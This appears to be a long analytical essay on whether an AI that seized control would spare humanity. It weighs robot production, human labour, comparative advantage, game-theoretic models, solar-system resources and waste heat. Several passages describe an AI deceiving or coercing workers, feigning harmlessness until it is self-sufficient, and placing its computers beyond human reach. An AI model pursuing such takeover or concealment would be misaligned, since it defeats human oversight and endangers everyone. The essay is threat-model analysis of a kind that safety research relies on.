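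That makes the number of robots the next constraint. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots could do little useful work, and people bought them mainly for research or marketing. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

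The tightest bottleneck in building humanoid robots is the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and at current production of some types, the world could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many, so the robots best able to replace people would also be the hardest to make in large numbers.

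If Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people is about right, and one robot replaces one person, replacing them all would take several years even at 10 million robots a year. The estimate assumes that human managers and workers run the whole expansion. A superintelligence might do it faster, and robots could help build more robots, but it would still start with human labour. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate.

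Binder looks further ahead, to an economy that needs no human workers. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If these industries could make robots to replace their workers, the economy could double in size about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be slower at first because the economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. The first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

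*The industrial explosion*, an essay by the research group Forethought, predicts that growth will speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before their growth rate doubles. A reader commented that the essay may underestimate the minimum time a self-copying factory needs to double if it runs on solar panels, because the panels must first collect the energy needed to build a second factory.

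Fast growth could come before self-sufficiency, though. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a small obstacle to growth, but the AI still couldn't survive without the workers. A few tasks that are hard to automate could therefore protect people for years after explosive growth began. But Binder expects that somebody would have automated those tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold.

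An AI might also be able to do without robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves from common materials. Lee thinks something like this might be possible but could take decades to develop. There is no production trend to extrapolate for such machines, so they are the least predictable part of either forecast.

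### An AI that still needs some people

Planned Obsolescence considers it plausible that AI systems could seize control of the world while still depending on people for important physical jobs. They could pay, deceive or threaten the workers they needed.

Those workers would not have to be experts. In their interview, Cotra and Lee can both imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them. Lee hopes nobody would put up with this, but thinks it would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the forecaster suggests a similar step towards a robot economy, with superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through building jobs by phone.

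Cotra thinks that the number of people an AI needs matters a great deal. An AI that needs tens of millions of people spread over every continent has to keep most of the world economy going, and can hardly starve half of humanity without disrupting the other half. If it needs only a few thousand, it might get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and everyone else would lose the protection of being needed. Lee doubts that a few thousand people would be enough until robots were good enough for the AI to need no one.

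Dependence on humans also gives an AI a reason to become self-sufficient. An AI that could be ruined by a strike or a war would want its own power stations and chip factories, and it would want to look harmless until it had them. So good behaviour by an AI that can't yet survive alone is poor evidence of how it will behave once it can.

### From needed to useful

An AI that could survive without people might still do better with them. A later post on Planned Obsolescence separates three stages in the automation of an industry:

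- adequacy, when machines can produce at least something with nobody there to help;
- parity, when removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people;
- supremacy, when removing the people would *increase* output.

AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a grandmaster who teams up with a program can avoid weakening its play only by agreeing with every move. For the industry that produces and runs AI, adequacy is the point at which an AI could kill everyone without also destroying itself, and supremacy is the point at which people are no longer worth the trouble of dealing with them or the cost of feeding them. Between the two, an indifferent AI would have a selfish reason to keep people working.

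A well-known principle in economics seems to show that supremacy can never come. The principle is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky explains it in his essay for MIRI with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | 10 hot dogs take | 15 buns take | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
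|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at making both, but in the time it takes to make ten hot dogs it could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania could make only 15 in the time it takes to make ten hot dogs. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, so both countries save work when it specialises in hot dogs.

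Comparative advantage suggests that humans would always have something to sell to an AI, but the calculation assumes that the humans are there anyway. It leaves out the food they eat and the land they live on, which Yudkowsky argues an AI would take into account.

If a machine can do a job for $2 a day, nobody will pay a person more than $2 to do it. If food and shelter cost $3 a day, the person is still better off with the job than without it, and the employer loses nothing, but the person can't live on the wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that comparative advantage identifies who should do which task to get the most output, but not what anyone will be paid.

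Even a worker who covers their own upkeep may not be safe. Suppose their work is worth $4 a day to the AI, $1 more than their upkeep. If solar panels on the land that supports them would yield $5 a day, the AI does better by taking the land. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas. Europeans could have gained from trading with Native Americans, but that didn't make trade more profitable than taking their land.

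Horses are the standard example of workers who lost their value. For thousands of years, better technology raised the demand for them, because ploughs and carriages needed something to pull them. Then engines could do the pulling. Comparative advantage implies that there was presumably still some cart that it made sense for a horse to pull, but the work often no longer earned enough to cover the cost of its hay. Yudkowsky notes that horses went to glue factories, and there are fewer horses today than there used to be.

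The long rise before the fall matters for people who find present-day automation reassuring. Lee expects robots and people to work side by side for a long time, with a machine doing most of a job and a person bringing it parts or fixing it when it breaks. The machine makes that person more productive, just as the plough made the horse more productive, but a later machine could still do the person's part as well.

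Unlike horses, people own things. If machines make the economy grow enormously, someone with a modest share in it could live well without working. This is a good reply to fears about wages when a government protects property, but it doesn't explain why an AI that can take whatever it likes would respect that share.

The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* defends a more hopeful view of work. One reply is that its argument rests on doubting that AI will become capable and cheap enough, and that comparative advantage adds nothing to it. That seems right. If AI stayed expensive, or remained poor at some physical jobs, people could earn a living from those jobs whether or not comparative advantage held. People would starve, even though comparative advantage still held, if machines could do everything for less than the price of a person's food.

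### Thompson's four cases

Wages matter less if the AI can take what people make. Thompson shows that even an AI indifferent to people often gains by not taking it. In each of his four cases, the AI wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own.

**People can impose sanctions.** The AI can buy zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The payoffs are:

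| What happens | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | Eₐ | Eₕ |
| It steals, and people do nothing | Sₐ | −Hₕ |
| It steals, and people impose sanctions | −Pₐ | −Cₕ |

The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so Sₐ > Eₐ > −Pₐ. People will impose sanctions only if they would lose less from the sanctions than from the theft. Suppose they would lose 10 from the theft. If they would lose 4 from sanctions, they will impose them, and the AI, knowing this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from sanctions, they will put up with the theft, and the AI, knowing this, steals the zinc.

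**People can flee to a rival AI.** Here the AI is too strong for sanctions, but equally strong AIs control other places. It can steal everything and get S, or it can "skim" and get a smaller amount, T, leaving people enough that they stay. After a full theft, people move what production they can to a rival that takes less, and from then on the first AI gets only s. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers skimming when

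δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted loss from driving people away, and the right side is what the AI gives up now by skimming. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.5, so it doesn't need much patience.

People who left could take their skills and some of their equipment, but not the ore or the farmland. Their threat to leave therefore gives them bargaining power only if the AI wants their work more than the land they occupy.

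**One patient AI rules everyone.** People have no rival to flee to, so the AI can take whatever they produce. But if it takes everything this year, they will be less able to produce anything next year and have less reason to. The same inequality as before determines whether the AI steals or charges a moderate tax, and with the same numbers it again chooses the tax whenever δ is at least 0.5.

Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity. He expects an AI to be very patient, because it has backups and no natural lifespan. It might promise a fixed tax rate so that people felt safe enough to invest. If it kept people as slaves, it would have reason to feed, educate and treat them well enough to keep them productive. Thompson says this would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty", but it would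 not protect them from cruelty that benefited the AI.

**An AI with no long-term stake pays in advance.** Suppose the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same zinc. It then has no reason to take only a share so that people keep producing. But people who expect the theft will produce only what they need for themselves, leaving hardly anything to steal. To get more zinc, the AI has to pay for it before anyone makes it.

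The AI does so if its discount factor for the delay, β, is at least Iₐ/Eₐ, where Iₐ is what it gets from ignoring people and doing something else, and Eₐ is what it gets from the zinc. If ignoring people is worth 4 and the zinc is worth 5, the threshold is 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people to live at subsistence.

When the AI pays, people get the full gains from trade, so they do better in this case than under the patient ruler, even though Thompson presents it as the bleakest. This result depends on the game ending as soon as people deliver the zinc. An AI with no future dealings to protect could collect the zinc and then take its payment back, and people who expected that would not accept the payment.

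Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

1. People can't impose credible sanctions.
2. They have nowhere to flee.
3. The AI is short-sighted.

### What patience does when machines want the land

The model's weak point is that it leaves out the option of removing people and replacing them with machines. In the model, the AI can only buy, steal, skim, tax or ignore what people produce, so human output is always worth having.

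Thompson defends this with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at producing zinc, but its thinking would be more valuable in interstellar engineering, so it should leave the zinc to us. This argument depends on the AI having a fixed amount of thinking to allocate, but it can build more computers, and a simple program in a mining robot is enough to dig up zinc. The AI can't as easily get more land and energy, both of which people use.

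Adding that option changes the third case. Suppose the AI collects 6 units a year by taxing people. It could use 20 units once to replace them with machines that would produce 7 a year from the same land and energy, starting next year. The AI would then gain 1 extra unit a year forever, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) units today, where δ is its discount factor. If δ is 0.9, the gain is worth 9 units, less than the 20 required, so the AI keeps the people. If δ is 0.99, the gain is worth 99 units, so the AI replaces them.

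In Thompson's version, patience protects people because a patient AI looks after next year's tax base. In this version of the third case, a patient AI is willing to accept a large loss now for a slightly better use of the land later, and that dooms people. If Thompson is right that AIs will be very patient, this version is more dangerous.

The result reverses if machines would bring in less than 6. This is certainly the case while the AI can't maintain itself, and it might remain so for some time afterwards, because people already live where they work and an AI with plenty of empty desert could build there first. The AI might also want some people as a reserve, though a reserve doesn't have to include eight billion people. *Planned Obsolescence* mentions that a self-sufficient AI would have to guard against geomagnetic storms, which can damage electrical equipment. People could help repair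 the damage if the robots failed.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people and harms them only through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that they would try harder to do so as the harm grew. They would have more reason to try, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have.

Despite its limits, the model shows that an AI that is indifferent to people and overwhelmingly stronger than them would not necessarily ruin them if it values their work. It also describes fairly well the years when the AI still needs humans. After that, the outcome depends on how much a person's land and energy are worth to an AI that can also use the rest of the solar system.

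### Bees, jellyfish and mosquitoes

Another argument for expecting peace comes from biology. Species with different interests share the planet, and one rarely wipes out another. Some species help each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone because the geladas make it easier to catch rodents. Humans could kill off bees but protect them for their pollination. Other species avoid each other. A swimmer who meets a jellyfish moves away, which is much easier than ridding the sea of jellyfish. Most species ignore each other, as people ignore nearly all plankton.

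An AI might therefore work with us, avoid us or ignore us. According to this argument, greater power wouldn't obviously change this, because an AI that could destroy humanity more easily could also avoid humanity or cooperate with it more easily. Attacking a weaker group can also take a lot of resources, since desperate people fight back unpredictably.

Counting relationships between species is misleading, however. Humans and plankton mostly leave each other alone because they live in different places and need different things. The better comparison is with species such as chimpanzees, which live where people want to farm or log. Human indifference has often been deadly to these species. Supporters of the argument accept this and say that the outcome would depend on the AI's goals. But an AI that wants ever more energy would resemble people logging a forest much more than people swimming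 among plankton.

If every option takes fewer resources, the best choice can also change. Suppose that removing a group takes 100 units of resources and frees land worth 20 units, while avoiding the group takes 10 and frees nothing. Avoidance is better. If technology then cuts the resources needed for both by a factor of 100, removal takes 1 unit and avoidance takes 0.1. Removal is now much better, because the land it frees is still worth 20.

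Technology may help cooperation more than it helps avoidance. People might happily pay ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job to them, and *Comparative advantage and AI* includes the view that trade usually fails because the parties can't coordinate, not because one is more powerful. An AI could explain a job to us, which removes one obstacle to trade but doesn't reduce the resources needed to keep us alive. According to a reply in the same discussion, humans are getting close to being able to kill every mosquito and might do it even if mosquitoes could trade. The reply adds that one of the main things holding us back is some affection for nature, which an indifferent AI would not have.

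## What Earth offers compared with the rest of the solar system

Earth receives almost none of the Sun's energy, but it has about half the total mass of the rocky planets and all the working factories. How much an AI would want Earth depends on how far the AI has already expanded. An AI with a few power stations could find nearly everything it needed here, while one with collectors all around the Sun would gain almost nothing from Earth's share of the light.

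### Energy and matter

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight that reaches Earth is therefore about 8,000 times what people use, and the Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times.

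An AI could easily power ten times today's industry from Earth, but not a project to send machines to other galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate the energy needed to send self-copying machines to every reachable galaxy. If each machine weighs 30 grams, their most demanding design needs six hours of power from collectors surrounding the Sun. Collectors that caught only the sunlight reaching Earth would take about 1.5 million years to supply the same energy.

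Earth does better as a source of matter. The last column of the table below gives the energy needed for one kilogram to escape a body's gravity, calculated as half the square of the escape velocity, without accounting for air resistance or the Sun's gravity.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Energy to lift 1 kg (million joules) |
|---|---|---|
| The four giant planets | 445 | 230 to 1,800 |
| Earth | 1 | 63 |
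| Venus | 0.82 | 54 |
| Mars | 0.11 | 13 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 9 |
| The Moon | 0.012 | 3 |
| All the asteroids in the main belt | 0.0004 | under 0.2 |

The giant planets are mostly hydrogen, helium and ices, and what rock they have lies under thousands of kilometres of other material. The asteroids are easy to mine, but *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, cites a mass of only 2.39 × 10²¹ kg for the whole belt, about 1/2,500 of Earth's. So Schmidhuber's remark that most resources lie in space is true of energy and hydrogen, but only about half of the iron and silicon that machines could easily reach is in space.

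Earth's gravity makes its material harder to use in space, but not enough to deter a capable AI. Escaping that gravity takes 63 million joules per kilogram, which a kilogram of solar collector producing 100 watts in orbit would generate in about a week. Today's rockets are the bigger problem. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), SpaceX's Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant to put 150 tonnes into low orbit, or 30 kg for every kilogram delivered. An AI with better launchers, or a mine on the Moon, could use much less.

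### Is the biosphere worth burning?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares repeats from memory an estimate from his paper with Benson-Tilsen that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as it receives from a day's sunlight. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning them all would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules. Per square metre of land, that is about nine times the energy of a day's sunlight, which is close to the estimate.

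The comparison looks less impressive for the planet as a whole, because the oceans hold very little living matter and the air and clouds stop some sunlight from reaching the ground. Burning all living matter on Earth would release about as much energy as the planet intercepts from the Sun in a day and a half.

An AI could also burn the plants on a piece of land only once. A power station converts perhaps a third of the energy in wood to electricity, and a solar panel converts about a fifth of the light that falls on it. At those rates, it would take about two weeks for solar panels to generate more electricity than burning the plants on the same land. The land would be worth far more to an AI than the plants, as it is to a farmer who clears a forest to plant crops.

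An early AI that used energy at the rate people do now could run for about 30 years by burning the biosphere. But it would have to gather and dry the fuel, and coal, gas and uranium are much more concentrated. It would probably also still need human workers, who depend on the biosphere for food. A late AI with collectors all around the Sun could collect as much energy as the whole biosphere contains in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

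Even a small net gain would be enough for Soares's argument, and he may well be right that there is one. In his comments on the essay, Christiano accepts that an AI could develop slightly faster by harvesting the biosphere, but calls this a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth liveable while industry grows.

### Taking Mercury apart

The most detailed plan for collecting the Sun's energy is in the 2013 preprint by Armstrong and Sandberg, who were then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They assume that people or their machines will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. They claim only that known physics allows the plan, not that anybody will carry it out.

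Their raw material is Mercury, which is close to the Sun, rich in metal and fairly easy to launch from. Half of its mass would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with collectors weighing 3.92 kg per square metre. That is as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions about the work:

- It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
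- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch gets back to Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
- Turning material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the material is suitable.

A square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance catches about 9 billion watts of sunlight, and about a thirtieth of that, 300 million watts, goes into lifting material. At 9 million joules per kilogram, that lifts 34 kg a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material makes nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors, which then power more lifting. Each five-year round therefore multiplies the collecting area several hundred times, and about six rounds are enough to surround the Sun.

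Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. The result doesn't depend much on the exact growth rate. If each round multiplied the solar collector area by only 50, dismantling the planet would take ten rounds, or about 50 years.

Heat is a more serious problem. Near the end of the plan, a large part of the Sun's power goes to Mercury, and any power that doesn't lift material heats the planet. thequantummilkman calculates that if all of the Sun's power heated Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000.

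These limits slow the work down. If every joule used for lifting produced one joule of heat, which is a more optimistic assumption than Armstrong and Sandberg's, taking Mercury apart would take about 50 years at a surface temperature of 4,000 kelvin and about 850 years at 2,000. Earth would take far longer, about 15,000 years at 2,000 kelvin, because its gravity is stronger and it has less surface area for its mass.

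If an AI turned the whole Earth into something else, it would therefore probably do so later than people commonly imagine. But it could do great harm to people by using only the top few metres of the planet.

The 31-year schedule looks doubtful, but an AI could still build the swarm eventually, because it may not need all that metal. Armstrong and Sandberg think the collectors would most likely be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. Enough iron film to surround the Sun would weigh about 3 × 10²⁰ kg, a thousandth of Mercury's mass and about a seventh of the asteroid belt's. The struts and the equipment for turning light into power would add to this. thequantummilkman suggests mining the asteroids once Mercury becomes too hot, since many small bodies have more surface from which to lose heat.

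### Darkness, cold and heat from a swarm

Collectors at Mercury's distance would come between Earth and the Sun. How much light got past them would depend on how well the AI arranged their orbits. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a formula for collectors that avoid collisions but otherwise move at random, so that they often shade one another. The share of light they catch is

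1 − e^(−τ)

where τ is their total area divided by the area of a sphere at the same distance. If the two areas are equal, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, τ is 1 and the collectors catch 63% of the light. The other 37% gets through. To catch 99% they would need about 4.6 times as much area. With perfectly tidy orbits the smaller swarm could catch nearly everything, so Earth would keep somewhere between none and 37% of its sunlight.

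If the collecting area grew as fast as in the plan, Earth would lose the first 1% of its sunlight only about three and a half years before the swarm was complete.

Soares says that the biosphere would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun. It might, depending on what happens to the energy. Computers and factories turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which the swarm has to radiate away or melt. If it radiates evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared instead of visible light. The planet would then be dark but not necessarily frozen. Crops can't grow on infrared, so people would still starve unless they could grow food under lamps. Earth would freeze if the AI aimed its radiators away from the planets, or used much of the energy to launch probes.

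A swarm outside Earth's orbit would instead overheat Earth. Sunlight could still reach us, but the collectors would send heat back towards the Sun and the planets inside the swarm. According to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?*, a complete swarm near Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees, enough to vaporise the oceans.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that a Dyson sphere made of solar cells would have to lie beyond Earth's orbit to let life on Earth continue. His partial swarm, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees, but it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, Mercury has only about 1 × 10²³ kg of silicate rock, most of which isn't silicon. The obvious larger supplies are Venus and Earth, so the design that changes our climate least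 might still require mining one of them.

An AI that wanted Earth to have light could also leave a gap in an inner swarm. The gap would have to be larger than Earth's share of the sunlight suggests, because the Sun is a wide disc rather than a point. To leave the whole disc visible from Earth, collectors at Mercury's distance would have to stay out of a circle about 430,000 km in radius. The circle would cover about one part in 70,000 of the sphere at that distance, and it would have to move with Earth. Collectors further out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth.

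### Why waste heat is the earlier danger

Long before an AI could dim the Sun, its factories could make Earth too hot. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and the planet has to become warmer to radiate the extra heat into space. Balbi and Lingam give a simple approximation for the warming:

ΔT/T ≈ Q/((1 − A) × S)

T is Earth's present surface temperature, about 288 kelvin, and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3.

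For 10 degrees of warming, Q has to be about 33 watts per square metre. Multiplied by Earth's surface area, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or some 800 times the energy people use now. Today's waste heat is only 0.04 watts per square metre, which is why it hardly matters beside the greenhouse effect. But energy use would need to double only about ten times:

| Doublings since 2022 | Heat released (watts) | Warming (degrees) |
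|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 |
| 7 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3 |
| 9 | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 6 |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 12 |
| 12 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 40 |

Balbi and Lingam cite models by Strona and Bradshaw in which a rapid rise of 6 degrees is enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. Sherwood and Huber proposed that a rise of 12 degrees could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. With a rise of around 42 degrees, the planet could start to lose its oceans.

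The table probably understates the danger because it leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. With these included, each level of warming could arrive a doubling or more earlier. For two industrialised regions in 2100, the formula gives about 0.36 degrees of warming, while a detailed climate simulation gives 0.44 to 0.54.

At 2% growth a year, roughly the average since 1800, ten doublings take about 350 years. Binder expects a machine-run economy to double about once a year after a slower start, and if energy use kept pace, ten doublings would take little more than a decade. Most of the warming would come at the end. Three years before the 12-degree mark, the table shows only 1.5 degrees.

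The amount of heat added also depends on the type of power station. Nuclear reactors release heat that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, and add heat only because they reflect less of it. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black panels would have to cover about a third of Earth's surface to warm it by 10 degrees. That is slightly more than all the land, so the panels would cover all the farmland before causing that much warming.

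A swarm becomes dangerous only at a much larger scale. The 1.7 × 10¹⁶ watts that would warm Earth by 10 degrees are about one part in 22 billion of the Sun's output. A swarm could capture more than 200 million times as much power and still dim Earth by only about 1%. Christiano likewise thinks that climate damage from rapid industrialisation is more important and easier to believe than the Dyson sphere.

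An AI could avoid most of the heating if it moved its industry into space early enough. It could also put a sunshade between Earth and the Sun. Blocking about a seventh of the sunlight would roughly cancel 10 degrees of warming from waste heat, although crops would get less light. But an indifferent AI would take either step only if doing so helped its own work.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to test whether computing can be done in space. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its AI chips on satellites. Bain & Company, a consultancy, reports that the start-up Starcloud demonstrated computing in orbit the same year, and that SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission in January 2026 for approval of an "orbital data center system". According to Forethought, the application covers up to a million satellites. Nandlall (2026) writes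 in *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* that by June SpaceX had also unveiled a first system, called AI1.

The systems actually in orbit are much smaller. One of the larger projects is China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had used them to run Qwen3, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The main attraction of computing in orbit is energy. A solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night gets nearly constant sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. The main obstacle is the launch price, about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that building and running one gigawatt of computing in orbit for five years would cost $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram and $35 billion at $100, compared with $37.6 billion for a grid-powered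 data centre on the ground.

Starship would have to become reusable for prices to fall that far. It had flown 11 times by early 2026, but SpaceX had not yet reused the upper stage, the part that reaches orbit. Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will make up a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they could account for much of the computing capacity companies build later in the 2030s.

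BCG, another consultancy, is less hopeful and calculates that computing in orbit is 2.5 to 3 times as expensive as on the ground today and will still be about 1.5 times as expensive in ten years. Much of the disagreement is about launch prices, which BCG's main forecast has falling by two-thirds, to about $500 per kilogram. If BCG assumes that Starship delivers everything SpaceX hopes for, the extra cost of computing in orbit shrinks to between 10% and 20%, which is close to Forethought's result.

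BCG and Forethought also differ on cooling. An orbital data centre is surrounded by vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiating it. Nandlall compares it to a thousand chips sealed in a thermos flask. BCG says that a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 400 square metres of radiator, and expects cooling to remain one of the main bottlenecks. Forethought thinks that light carbon-fibre panels could provide the cooling for 2 to 5% of the total cost, a smaller share than on Earth. Nobody has yet used such panels at close to the required scale.

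Repairs may be a harder problem. A chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and Forethought expects a data centre there to lose about 9% of its computing power every year. BCG says that radiation can make unprotected electronics fail within 30 to 50 days, and that robots able to service satellites routinely are probably more than a decade away.

An AI that moved its computers into orbit with this technology would have more energy, but it would therefore still need rockets and chip factories on the ground to replace those computers. These forecasts assume that people do the engineering, and Forethought excludes an AI that transforms the economy. Such an AI might solve the launch and repair problems sooner, though it would have to use Earth's factories.

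### Where an AI would put its machines

Early on, an AI's reasons to stay on Earth would come mostly from what people have already built, such as power grids, mines and chip plants. Earth also has air and water to carry away heat, and its atmosphere blocks radiation. An AI starting anywhere else would have to bring or build substitutes for all of this.

An AI's machines would also be closer together on Earth. A signal can reach the far side of the planet in about a tenth of a second, but it would take more than six minutes to cross a swarm of machines the size of Mercury's orbit. That delay matters little to computers working on separate problems, but it is a severe handicap for a system whose parts constantly need one another's results, as they do when companies train large AI models. BCG expects training to remain on the ground for a similar reason.

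*Prediction*, an online essay, argues that an AI with almost any long-term goal would use this advantage to turn Earth's surface into a giant computer. More computing power would help it make better plans and defeat rivals, so it would build the computer first and pursue its final goal later. An AI that discounts the future heavily enough might not be willing to wait.

A commenter raises the stronger objection that a planet is a bad shape for a computer. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so it sheds heat poorly, and computers in orbit around the Sun would have more energy and more room to cool. The essay's author replies that computers on the surface would be an intermediate step, and suggests running them mainly on Earth's internal heat. Balbi and Lingam's figure for the heat from radioactivity inside Earth comes to about 4 × 10¹³ watts, less than twice the power people use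 today. An AI could extract the heat already stored in the rock at a faster rate, but it would still have to shed that heat at the surface.

In *Novacene* (2019), the scientist James Lovelock argued that intelligent machines living on Earth would need a cool planet as much as we do, and would want to keep the living things that help to regulate its temperature. That need could make an AI more careful with waste heat. But many computer chips work at 60 or 70 °C, so machines could tolerate warming that would kill us.

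An AI could also keep Earth cool by blocking sunlight. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If an AI blocked all of that sunlight, it could run nearly 6,000 times today's industry on the surface at roughly today's temperature. Lovelock's machines would then have the cool planet they needed, but this would kill plants and people.

As an AI grows, its reasons to expand beyond Earth become stronger. Space has much more energy and no clouds or storms, and machines on the Moon or an asteroid can launch material far more easily than machines on Earth. Distance from people may also be attractive, since it is hard to cut the power to a computer millions of kilometres away. But while the AI still depends on supplies from Earth, people could stop the rockets that carry them.

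None of these reasons requires an AI to shut down what it has on Earth. But people would be safer if it expanded mostly in space, because industry there would not add to the heat on Earth.

A final goal that concerns Earth itself could keep an AI here however much energy was available elsewhere. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth specifically into a giant data centre. Another might want to preserve the planet's landscapes, which would give it a reason to protect them from its own factories and from farmers, builders and miners.

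## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

An indifferent AI would take any net gain it could get from Earth, however small. An AI that cared slightly about people would weigh that gain against its concern for them, so the size of the gain would matter. Some researchers think the gain is so small that almost any concern would outweigh it, and that many people might therefore survive a takeover by an AI that hardly cared about them.

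### Earth, shelters or brain scans

An AI could spare people in several ways. It could keep Earth habitable by limiting its waste heat and moving much of its industry into space. It could let the environment collapse but keep people alive in sealed shelters. Or it could scan people's brains and store the data, perhaps to run each scan later as a mind on a computer, which researchers call an upload. Nobody can make an upload today, and people disagree about whether one would be the same person as the original.

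In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in 2025 what share of its eventual resources an AI would give up to spare humanity. He thinks keeping Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth, keeping people alive in shelters would take less than that, and keeping only uploads of people might take a trillionth or less.

Nearly all of this is the effect of delay. To shelter people, an AI could build up its industry at full speed until it was able to make the shelters, pause as necessary while it moved people in, and then carry on. Greenblatt expects this to slow the AI down by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping Earth habitable would mean doing more of the building in space, which he thinks would take less than three extra years and probably less than one. (Waste heat does most of its damage late in a rapid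 expansion, so an AI could wait until then to change its plans.)

Christiano also guessed that keeping Earth liveable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect AI to advance extremely fast should estimate hours or days instead. Nobody has produced an engineering plan for any of this, and moving eight billion people into shelters in a month would be an enormous job even for a very capable AI. An AI that aimed only to preserve the species could shelter a few thousand people and let the rest die.

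### What a month of delay is worth

Delay matters to an AI with ambitions beyond the solar system because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us ever faster. The longer a spacecraft waits to leave, the fewer of them it can ever reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, or about 20 billion galaxies. He estimates that this limit shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach.

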